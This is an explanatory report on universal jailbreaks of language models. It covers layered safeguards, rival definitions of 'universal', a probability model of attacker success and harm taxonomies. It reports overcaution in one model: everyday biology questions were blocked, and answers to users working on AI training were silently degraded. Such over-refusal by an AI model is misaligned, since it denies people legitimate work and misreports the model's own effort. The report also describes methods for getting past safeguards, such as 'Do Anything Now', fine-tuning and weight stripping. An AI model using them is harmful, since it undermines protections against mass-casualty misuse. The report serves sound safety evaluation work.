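# Universal Jailbreaks: The Harmful Content They Can Elicit and How to Evaluate Them

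## How AI systems are made to refuse harmful requests

A safeguard is anything a provider uses to stop harmful use of its model. Companies that sell access to large language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run several safeguards at once because each of them sometimes fails. Security engineers call this defence in depth. A universal jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets past an AI system's safeguards for most harmful requests in at least one subject area without being redesigned for each request. The safeguards it must defeat depend on the provider, the subject and the person asking.

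### One request, several layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The provider hosts the model, meaning it runs on the provider's computers and the user reaches it through a website or a programming interface. Most safeguards depend on the provider controlling the machines that every message passes through, in either direction.

The first layer is a written usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model. A policy alone stops only people who read it and choose to follow it, but it also defines what the technical layers should prevent. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to individual autonomy, when it develops its rules. Outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety help it test the rules against difficult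 prompts.

After its first round of training, on a vast body of text, a language model has no built-in safety rules, so developers add them in a later round called refusal training. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual methods. Developers give the model examples of good refusals to imitate, or they reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying written principles. The model should then decline the pathogen request without an outside filter.

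This layer works on the current conversation. Unless the provider supplies more, the model has no information about who is asking or what they asked in earlier conversations. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves capabilities intact, so a model that refuses a plain request may comply when the same request is put in another form. If developers overcorrect for this, the model refuses ordinary medical questions.

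Both effects appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model. On a set of biology prompts, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless requests, up from 1.1%.

A request that gets past the model's own training must still get past classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that screen inputs, outputs or internal signals and block those they score as harmful. OpenAI runs two in sequence on Astra's conversations. The first is fast and checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk.

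For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. When the activations match a pattern associated with harmful content, the system holds back the text, such as an answer about a pathogen, while a further check determines whether to release it to the user. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same input.

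Anthropic can respond to a flagged request by blocking it, adding instructions that steer the model's reply, or sending it to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, uses a weaker model as a fallback. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported that certain questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) went to Claude Opus 4.8. A user of such a system may get an answer even though the safeguard worked, so anyone testing it has to know which model replied.

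The Frontier Model Forum warns that language models used as text classifiers tend to miss a harmful task when a user splits it into innocent-looking parts or spreads it over several accounts. Classifiers that use a model's activations take less compute to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

Developers monitor accounts to catch misuse that is hard to see in a single exchange. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns that look like abuse only in aggregate. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to closer review, and may then apply stricter refusals or ban them. A user who tries forty variants of a question about a pathogen in one evening is much easier to spot from the account's activity than from any one message. However, developers who review activity after the fact cannot take back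 an answer the user already has.

Monitoring also requires the provider to keep data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company cannot detect the most sophisticated misuse if it checks each interaction separately and then discards the record, because the misuse may span many sessions and accounts, some of them opened with stolen credentials. Anthropic therefore began retaining data for 30 days with Fable 5. Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept, and Anthropic has since announced a version in which the records are kept in the customer's own cloud storage.

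AI companies can reserve some capabilities for trusted users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak Blue, for vetted security professionals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates that a software flaw is usable) under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Vetting establishes a user's identity and stated purpose, but it gives no protection if someone else takes over the account, which is one of the threats OpenAI says it plans for.

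Developers do not expect these layers to stop every harmful answer. In biology, OpenAI says it worries less about a single response that slips past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and that refusals, blocks and bans would add up to serious friction along the way. This is reasonable for isolated failures, but a bypass that keeps working from one step to the next removes much of the friction, so developers treat reusable attacks as a separate problem.

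### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and open weights

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, but sources differ on which safeguards they mean. In its published robustness tests, OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts that circumvent refusal training, and it runs those tests with the production classifiers off. Anthropic also uses the word for prompts that get past classifiers. An attack that succeeds in OpenAI's tests may fail against the product people use, where the classifiers are on.

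Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, although safety reports often cover both. The attacker hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is usually the victim of a prompt injection, and the harm may be a leaked file or an unauthorised payment.

Terms for prompt injection also vary. OpenAI calls an attack "indirect" when the instructions are hidden in text from a third party, and "direct" when a user tries to override the instructions of the system or its developer. It reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%. This result doesn't show whether the model will help a user who wants to do harm.

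A person who can download a model does not need a jailbreak to get harmful content from it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy and alter it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests safeguards by attacking them, describes in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* how few safeguards remain in such copies. Basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the person running the copy can switch off any accompanying classifier. The developer cannot repair a weakness once the weights are out, and it cannot monitor accounts or limit access on copies it does not host.

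According to the Frontier Model Forum, training a model on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo its safety training. This can also happen to hosted models, because some providers let customers train them further on their own data, so the Forum suggests that providers screen the customers or the data.

The remaining option for open-weight models is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI reports early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, though it is still unclear how precise or effective filtering is in practice. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, because the knowledge useful for vaccine work overlaps with the knowledge useful for weapons, and because a user can restore missing information through later training or by including it in the conversation.

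### Why protection depends on the subject

Providers do not guard equally against all harm domains, which are broad kinds of harmful content such as fraud, biological weapons and cyberattack. A request for a fraudulent letter to a pensioner meets fewer obstacles than a request about a pathogen. OpenAI's two-stage monitor covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic says that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud, scams or general financial crime, but that separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics.

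Other domains also have automated checks. In 2025, Anthropic described classifiers that look for attempts to produce spam, and it compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. But the most expensive real-time blocking is limited to a few domains, and most of the others rely heavily on the model's trained refusals.

The obvious reason is that a successful biological attack could kill far more people than a scam could. Another is that every additional classifier uses computing power and blocks some innocent users, and Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

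AISI offers a further explanation: a domain with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend without spoiling the product. This fits fraud fairly well, because a convincing letter from a bank reads much the same whether the bank or a fraudster wrote it. It fits biology less well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Providers guard biology heavily even though it is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. This suggests that the level of protection depends mostly on how severe the harm could be.

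The resulting protection is uneven. AISI found it often much easier to jailbreak a model on subjects other than biological misuse, and even within one domain, its testers found harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and AISI attributes the rest mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences.

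### The safety margin

Requests range gradually from harmless to dangerous, and every classifier wrongly blocks some harmless ones and misses some dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests the "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A larger margin means the system misses fewer harmful requests. It also means that a weak jailbreak may only unlock help with requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless to begin with.

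Safeguards against harmful requests can also block ordinary users' harmless ones. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, a claim less precise than the 85% figure. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

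In cybersecurity, the same trade-off has gone the other way, toward stricter blocking. After an outside report of a bypass led to the model's temporary suspension in June, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly warns customers that extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

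Users care about how a system restricts them almost as much as how often it does. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 at first silently gave poorer answers to users who wanted help training frontier language models. Critics objected that they could no longer trust its answers, and Anthropic quickly switched to openly handing these requests to Opus 4.8. Even after that change, the newsletter judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

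### The vocabulary of testing

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in harmful compliance. An answer counts as harmful compliance if it gives specific, relevant and usable help with a harmful request. Some developers instead publish the share of requests refused. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

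A static attack is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the target's answers. Static tests are easy to repeat, but they make newer models look more resistant than they are. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected older models to score lower on its static set because the prompts were built to break earlier models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that had supplied none of the training data.

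In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attack in response to how the target behaves, which is closer to what a determined person would do. OpenAI's adaptive tests give the attacker a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists nearly every attempt can therefore still fail when the attacker is allowed many.

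## What makes a jailbreak universal

Researchers use the word "universal" for at least four properties of a jailbreak. It may work on many requests within one harm domain, on requests in several domains, on models from several companies, or through the long series of exchanges that a harmful project takes. A jailbreak can have one of these properties without the others. In an early use of the term, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues called attacks "universal" if they worked on many requests and "transferable" if they worked on multiple models.

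### Requests, domains, models and exchanges

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain". By that standard, a jailbreak that got a model to answer nearly every question about chemical weapons would be universal even if it failed on requests about fraud.

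Working across domains is a stronger property. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, "even in potentially unrelated domains". Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that worked for cyberattack, weapons and prohibited sexual content.

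That kind of reach is harder to get when a provider protects one domain with its own classifiers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) reported that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Whatever worked on the other content presumably failed on biology, or the team would not have needed five hours there.

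A jailbreak's ability to work on more than one model is usually called transfer. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that jailbreak prompts often transfer, which suggests that models share weaknesses. Transfer helps an attacker who can practise on one system before attacking another, but it is separate from how many requests the jailbreak unlocks on either system. AISI's definition does not require transfer, since it describes universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests "for a given model".

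The remaining property is the length of the tasks a jailbreak allows. Davies describes universal jailbreaks as letting users carry out "harmful processes that require many model interactions", and contrasts them with getting a model to produce one toxic remark. CNAS calls this property depth and lists it separately from universality. Its scale runs from a single question and answer, to a conversation of several turns, to agentic work, in which the model carries out a long chain of actions on its own. A jailbreak might get a first answer to almost any biology question but fail when the user asks a follow-up.

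Claude Fable 5 illustrates why it helps to distinguish a jailbreak's depth from its breadth. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic work within days. Yet Anthropic maintained in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both claims can be true if AISI's jailbreak was deep but unlocked only a limited range of tasks.

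### Where the definitions disagree

Even people who use "universal" to mean that a jailbreak works across different requests disagree on how many requests it must unlock, how good the answers must be, and how much the attacker may change between requests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't specify what share of malicious requests a jailbreak must work on to be universal, so a "range" of them could mean a tenth or nearly all. Its wording on domains also varies. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary that accompanied the full report, AISI writes that universal jailbreaks override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories", which seems to refer to several domains. In practice, its testers use a stricter standard than either phrase suggests. They look for a high rate of compliance, and when they compare systems, they time how long an expert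 needs to find a jailbreak that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it.

Sharma and colleagues' written definition is stricter. The jailbreak must cover the vast majority of a domain and produce highly detailed and specific information, effectively turning the model into a version with no safeguards. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) restated the definition for a newer set of Anthropic classifiers and changed "vast majority" to "majority". The results section of that paper uses a stricter standard than its definition, applying "universal" to an attack that answered all eight of the testers' target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. An attack that answered six or seven counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

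*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal when its attack success rate is greater than 75% in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack that elicited answers to six of Anthropic's eight questions would not qualify, because its success rate would be exactly 75%, even though six is a clear majority. With a fixed threshold, two laboratories using the same test will count the same jailbreaks. However, a jailbreak with a 76% success rate counts as universal and one with 74% does not, although the two are about equally useful to an attacker.

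*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere, gives the most demanding definition. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as a function that turns any question into an input that gets the same response the question would get with unrestricted access. The conversion must be automatic or trivial for a person to perform. A jailbreak that worked on only 95% of questions, or on all of them but with vaguer answers, would not qualify.

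This disagreement had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it worked on only one request or a small group of similar ones. It also argued that recalling a widely used model over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that could "very broadly bypass" the safeguards and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities. CNAS noted that the severity was still contested, and that the administration emphasised that a trusted partner had reported the problem. The two sides had no shared standard for how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal.

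### Three test cases

Published definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how they classify three cases: a jailbreak that succeeds on 90% of harmful biology requests but on no cyber requests, one that succeeds on 40% of requests in every domain, and a technique that someone must rewrite for each new request.

| Definition | 90% in biology, none in cyber | 40% in every domain | Rewritten for each request |
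|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Universal in biology | Not universal | Can be universal if automated |
| Timm and colleagues | Universal | Not universal | Can be universal if a fixed procedure does the rewriting |
| Clymer and colleagues | Not universal, because some questions stay blocked | Not universal | Can be universal if the rewriting is automatic or trivial |
| AISI | Universal, unless the range must span several domains | Unclear | Unclear |
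| CNAS | Universal, but limited to one domain | Arguably universal | Not universal, because the added text changes |

A jailbreak that works in biology but fails in cyber should count as universal. A person trying to make a biological weapon gains nothing from help with cyberattacks, so the failure in cyber doesn't reduce the biological risk. If a jailbreak had to work across domains to count, evaluators would ignore an attack that had nearly defeated the safeguards in the domain where providers fear the most severe harm.

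The 40% jailbreak is harder to classify because an average over single attempts could mean two things. The jailbreak might always work on the same 40% of requests and never on the others. Its coverage, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests on which the jailbreak succeeds, could then never exceed 40%. Or every request might have a 40% chance of success on each attempt. At least one of five independent attempts would then succeed on any given request about 92% of the time, and a patient attacker would have something close to a universal jailbreak.

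If a technique has to be rewritten for each request, whether it works as a universal jailbreak depends on who or what does the rewriting. If a short program can do it, each further request takes the attacker almost no effort, and it makes little practical difference that the text changes. Timm and colleagues allow for this in their test design by counting a language model's rewrite as a static attack, as long as that model never sees how the target responds. But if an expert has to spend an afternoon adapting the technique to each question, the attacker has a useful method for finding narrow jailbreaks but doesn't have access to the whole domain.

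The better definitions all address how much effort the next request takes. In the sense that matters for long projects, a jailbreak is universal if a person who has used it on one harmful question can reuse it on most others in that domain with little extra effort.

### The argument from many answers

Why should providers worry more about universal jailbreaks than about narrow ones? The usual argument has three premises:

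1. A serious harmful project needs many separate answers from the model.
2. Finding a way past the safeguards is the costly part of getting those answers.
3. Somebody who finds a universal jailbreak pays that cost once and reuses the jailbreak for the rest of the project.

If all three are true, a universal jailbreak removes most of the protection safeguards offer against such projects, while a narrow one removes only a little.

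Whether a person needs many answers from the model depends on their training. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model's help than with the other means available, and Sharma and colleagues set three conditions for it to be significant for people without scientific training. The model must be reliable, because a novice can't check whether an answer is right. It must help with the vast majority of the distinct questions the person needs help with. Its answers must be detailed and correct rather than general. A trained specialist could fill gaps and spot mistakes, so the same number of blocked answers would hold that person back less.

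Clymer and colleagues likewise build their safety case around novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count only attempts that last more than two weeks. These criteria are assumptions, not findings about what real attackers do. The researchers chose them because they think help from an AI system would matter most for this kind of threat.

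There is good evidence that jailbreaks take a lot of work to find in the best-defended systems, but the evidence for other systems is poor. In one comparison, AISI's expert testers found universal biology jailbreaks for two leading models released six months apart, but needed ten minutes for one and over seven hours for the other. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic's testers attacked an older version of its classifiers, the four jailbreaks that worked on every target question took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates. The one such jailbreak against a newer version took 100 hours. By contrast, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost about $58 on average, so an attacker has much less need to reuse one.

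The model in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues provides a way to express the benefit of reuse. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day with an unprotected AI model. Making r requests then takes r/Q days. With safeguards, it takes r/Q + E(r), where E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards for those r requests. The model assumes that after this longer period the novice has the same chance of success as an unhindered novice after r/Q days. Safeguards reduce risk in the model because some people give up before putting in the extra time.

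With narrow jailbreaks, E(r) keeps rising because new requests call for new searches, whereas with a universal jailbreak it jumps once and then stays almost flat. Suppose each search takes seven hours and the project needs 20 answers. Twenty separate searches take 140 hours, while a single reusable jailbreak takes seven. This exaggerates the contrast, since a jailbreak for one question is probably easier to find than one for a whole domain, but the argument depends on the shape of the curve.

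Other people can also reuse a universal jailbreak. As Clymer and colleagues point out, someone with no harmful intent may find one and publish it, and a novice who could never have discovered it can then use it, spending only the time it takes to come across the post.

### Twenty answers at 75%

Whether a jailbreak with a 75% success rate gives an attacker close to complete access depends on how many answers the project needs and how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose that a project fails unless the attacker obtains all 20 answers it needs, and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.75.

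An attacker's chance of getting answers to all 20 questions depends heavily on the number of tries allowed per question. If each try has a 75% chance of success, an attacker with one try per question can expect 15 answers, but the chance of getting the complete set is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. With three tries, the chance of at least one success on a given question is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98.4%, and the chance of completing the set is (1 − 0.25³)²⁰, or about 73%. That chance rises to about 92% with four tries and 98% with five.

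The requirement that every answer be essential matters just as much. If the attacker could do without any two of the 20 answers, perhaps by finding them in a textbook, the chance of success with one try per question would rise from 0.3% to about 9%. If the attacker could do without any five, it would be about 62%. Sharma and colleagues require help with the "vast majority" of questions, not all of them, so the strict version of the calculation probably understates how useful a 75% jailbreak is to an attacker.

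Assuming that tries are independent tends to overstate the chance of completing the set. For example, sending a question again doesn't change its subject, so a classifier that blocked it once is likely to block it again. In the extreme case, a jailbreak with an average success rate of 75% always works on 15 of the 20 questions and never on the other five, so more tries never complete the set. In a milder case, the jailbreak works 95% of the time on half of the questions and 55% of the time on the other half. The average is still 75%, but three tries at each question give a 38% chance of completing the set, compared with 73% if every question had a 75% success rate.

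Failed attempts may also affect later ones. In the system that Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and identity checks make it difficult to open a new account. They propose measuring separately how long it takes to get around a ban, then adding that time to the attacker's total. The developer in their example also retrains its models on detected jailbreaks every 24 hours, so the safeguards may change from one day to the next.

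Dependence can help the attacker too. An adaptive attack may improve with each refusal, and an attacker who gets one answer can sometimes use it to ask a better question.

The attacker also has to know when to stop trying. The calculation assumes that users can recognise success, but a novice may not notice that an answer is wrong. Jailbreaks can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one kind of attack and to 32.3% under another. A jailbreak that gets answers to all 20 questions does not meet Sharma and colleagues' reliability condition if several answers are wrong in ways the user can't detect.

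The figures of 0.3% and 73% are therefore best read as illustrating how quickly the result changes with the number of tries. To find out where a real jailbreak falls, an evaluator has to repeat each request and report which ones fail every time.

### Objections and replies

A set of narrow jailbreaks may serve an attacker as well as one universal jailbreak. An attacker with 20 questions needs 20 answers, whether they come from one technique or several. If each narrow jailbreak takes ten minutes to find, 20 take less than three and a half hours, half the time AISI's experts needed for their harder universal jailbreak. People could also pool narrow jailbreaks so that no one person had to find them all.

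Defenders of the focus on universality can reply that narrow jailbreaks are not that easy to find in a well-guarded domain. Each new search produces more failed attempts for account monitoring to catch. A novice also can't collect all the necessary jailbreaks in advance, because many questions come up only after something goes wrong during the work. Anthropic's stated strategy for Fable 5 relies on this reasoning. The company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce, and to detect and shut down the ones that succeeded.

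This reply is convincing in some domains, but it depends on how much effort narrow jailbreaks take, which a test for universal jailbreaks alone doesn't measure. Clymer and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem. Testers receive a representative set of harmful requests and may fulfil them in any order and by any means, while the developer records how many they have fulfilled after each hour of effort. The resulting curve measures progress in the same way whether a tester uses one universal jailbreak or a dozen narrow ones. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument from many answers, but it undermines the inference that a system is safe because nobody has found a universal jailbreak for it.

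Another objection is that some harms need only one answer. In its draft scheme for rating cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, which could warrant a higher rating even if the jailbreak were narrow or unreliable. Unreliability offers little protection here because the attacker can keep trying. A jailbreak that works one time in 20 has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 60 independent tries.

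This objection is correct, and it limits the argument. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. In those cases, a provider has to ask whether anyone can get the dangerous answer at all, and knowing how wide a range of questions a jailbreak works on helps little. Universality remains the right concern for projects that need sustained help, and Sharma and colleagues see the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats they study as projects of this kind.

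The last objection is that a widely shared jailbreak won't last. Providers read the same forums as attackers, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well. A longer project also gives providers more time to patch the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suppose that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because the rest of the time goes on other work. At that rate, 20 answers take about a week, and the jailbreak has to survive several daily updates.

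But patching one version of a jailbreak may leave its underlying weakness in place. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques into new forms for their tests because the mechanism often still works after the original wording fails. Some weaknesses also come from a basic capability of the model and may take a long time to fix, which Anthropic treats as a reason to rate a jailbreak more severely. A provider may also never learn of a jailbreak that its finder keeps private, unless monitoring detects it.

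How much time a developer has to respond to a universal jailbreak depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated one that suddenly defeated all of a model's safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a response within one month would have been fast enough. That result came from illustrative settings, including the assumption that attempts to cause harm are slow. The researchers acknowledge that a one-month response would be too late if the jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

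## Policy violations, illegal content and severe harm

A universal jailbreak may elicit anything from erotic fiction to help with a nerve agent, and some providers forbid both. How dangerous the jailbreak is depends on which requests it gets a model to answer and why the provider was blocking them. Companies' usage policies overlap with the harm categories researchers use in safety tests, but the two serve different purposes and omit different things.

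### What the safeguards hold back

Harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons might cover how to make, obtain or deliver one. Cyberattacks include malicious software, break-ins and sabotage of the systems that run power or water supplies. A model might also help someone plan a violent or terrorist attack, recruit for it or incite others to carry it out. Organised crime includes making drugs and other illegal goods, and trafficking people or guns. Fraud includes forged documents, impersonation and scams.

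Other domains mostly concern harm to one person at a time. A user in distress may ask about suicide, self-injury or extreme dieting, and is usually the person at risk. Sexual exploitation includes child sexual abuse material, grooming, and intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Hate speech demeans people for characteristics such as race or religion, while harassment can target anyone. Privacy abuse includes tracking a person or exposing their home address. Disinformation can range from a single false medical claim to a network of fake accounts before an election.

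In some of these domains, the model's output causes harm directly. A defamatory article hurts its target as soon as someone circulates it. With weapons, someone still has to use the output to carry out an attack.

This difference affects how strictly testers judge an answer. AILuminate, a benchmark from the AI testing association MLCommons, checks whether chatbots give unacceptable answers in 12 hazard categories. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) define what counts as unacceptable in each. For most crimes, a model may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. For child sexual exploitation, it may give information about the subject but may not describe the abuse.

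### Five lists compared

OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) take effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has 15 sections of rules that apply to every user, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has four short groups of rules.

AILuminate divides its categories into physical hazards, nonphysical hazards and contextual hazards, which are harmful in some settings and acceptable in others. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety. Its taxonomy has three domains and ten subdomains, each linked to US and international law.

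| Content | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | AILuminate | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRNE weapons | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Broader rules only | Own category | Four subdomains |
| Conventional weapons | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Broader rules only | Illegal gun-making, under nonviolent crimes | One subdomain, for illegal weapons |
| Cyberattack | Explicit ban | Explicit ban, in detail | Explicit ban | Under nonviolent crimes | Absent, except phishing and a few related items |
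| Violence and terrorism | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Under violent crimes | Two subdomains |
| Drugs, trafficking, other crime | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Mostly under nonviolent crimes | One subdomain |
| Fraud and scams | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Under nonviolent crimes | Fraud has a subdomain; scams share one with privacy |
| Self-harm | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Own category | Absent |
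| Child sexual exploitation | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Own category | Absent |
| Sexual content about consenting adults | No general ban | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Own category, which testers may switch off | Absent |
| Hate and harassment | Harassment and hate-based violence | Both | Both | Hate has a category; harassment falls under several | Only where it incites violence |
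| Privacy abuse | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Own category | Shares a subdomain with scams |
| Disinformation | Deceit, impersonation, election interference | Three sections | Misleading claims on set topics | Absent, though defamation has a category | Absent |
| Getting round safeguards | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Explicit ban | Not a category | Not a category |

The companies' policies agree on most serious crimes and differ more on sex, politics and speech. Google has no separate weapons rule, but its bans on illegal activity, terrorism and violence would cover most requests for help with weapons.

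FORTRESS deliberately leaves out offensive cyber operations and harms that mainly affect individual or societal well-being, so a model could get a perfect score and still help with a cyberattack or encourage a suicide. Knight and colleagues say they excluded these areas because objective risk thresholds for automated grading are hard to set and harmful uses are hard to separate from legitimate ones. They regard both areas as important for future work.

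AILuminate covers more ground, but its nonviolent crimes category groups together offences as different as hacking, money laundering, arson, drug production and labour trafficking. MLCommons has kept the 12 categories as the project has grown. According to its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the benchmark family now includes tests of jailbreaks as well as ordinary prompts.

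Company policies also contain rules that have little to do with dangerous content. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty and real-money gambling, and Anthropic forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. OpenAI justifies this rule partly on safety grounds, saying that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards, but a jailbreak that produced only training data for a rival chatbot would be of little concern for biosecurity.

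### Breaking a policy, breaking the law and enabling severe harm

A **policy violation** is a use that the provider has forbidden. The provider writes the rule, decides whether someone has broken it and can grant exceptions. OpenAI approves some otherwise forbidden uses for specific partners, so a request that breaks the rules for one customer can be allowed for another. The provider also sets the penalties. Anthropic may warn, limit or suspend a user, and according to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to account restrictions.

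All three companies forbid users from bypassing their safeguards, although Anthropic makes an exception for people it has authorised. An outsider who jailbreaks a model without permission therefore violates the policy regardless of what the model outputs. OpenAI also bans unsolicited safety testing, a rule many well-meaning researchers would break. A policy violation is thus almost no evidence of how dangerous a jailbreak is.

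**Illegal content** is content that local law forbids people to make, possess or share. Most harmful answers are not illegal in this sense, because the law usually punishes what people do and intend. An explanation of how criminals launder money can appear in a police manual, and the same explanation may become evidence against someone who follows it. Child sexual abuse material is the main exception, because merely possessing it is a crime in most countries. OpenAI reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

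In FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues use existing laws to help choose subjects that governments already treat as serious, without relying on subjective moral definitions of harm. They link their chemical subdomain to the US statute against chemical weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and organised crime to US racketeering law and a United Nations convention. They state that these links do not mean that any particular response breaks the law.

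A response **enables severe harm** if it gives somebody substantial help, beyond what they could easily find elsewhere, towards killing or injuring many people or doing damage on a similar scale. This definition concerns consequences, so neither a provider's policy nor the law determines whether a response meets it. Ghosh and colleagues make a related distinction between a hazard, a potential source of harm, and risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. AILuminate's taxonomy sorts hazards and was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm.

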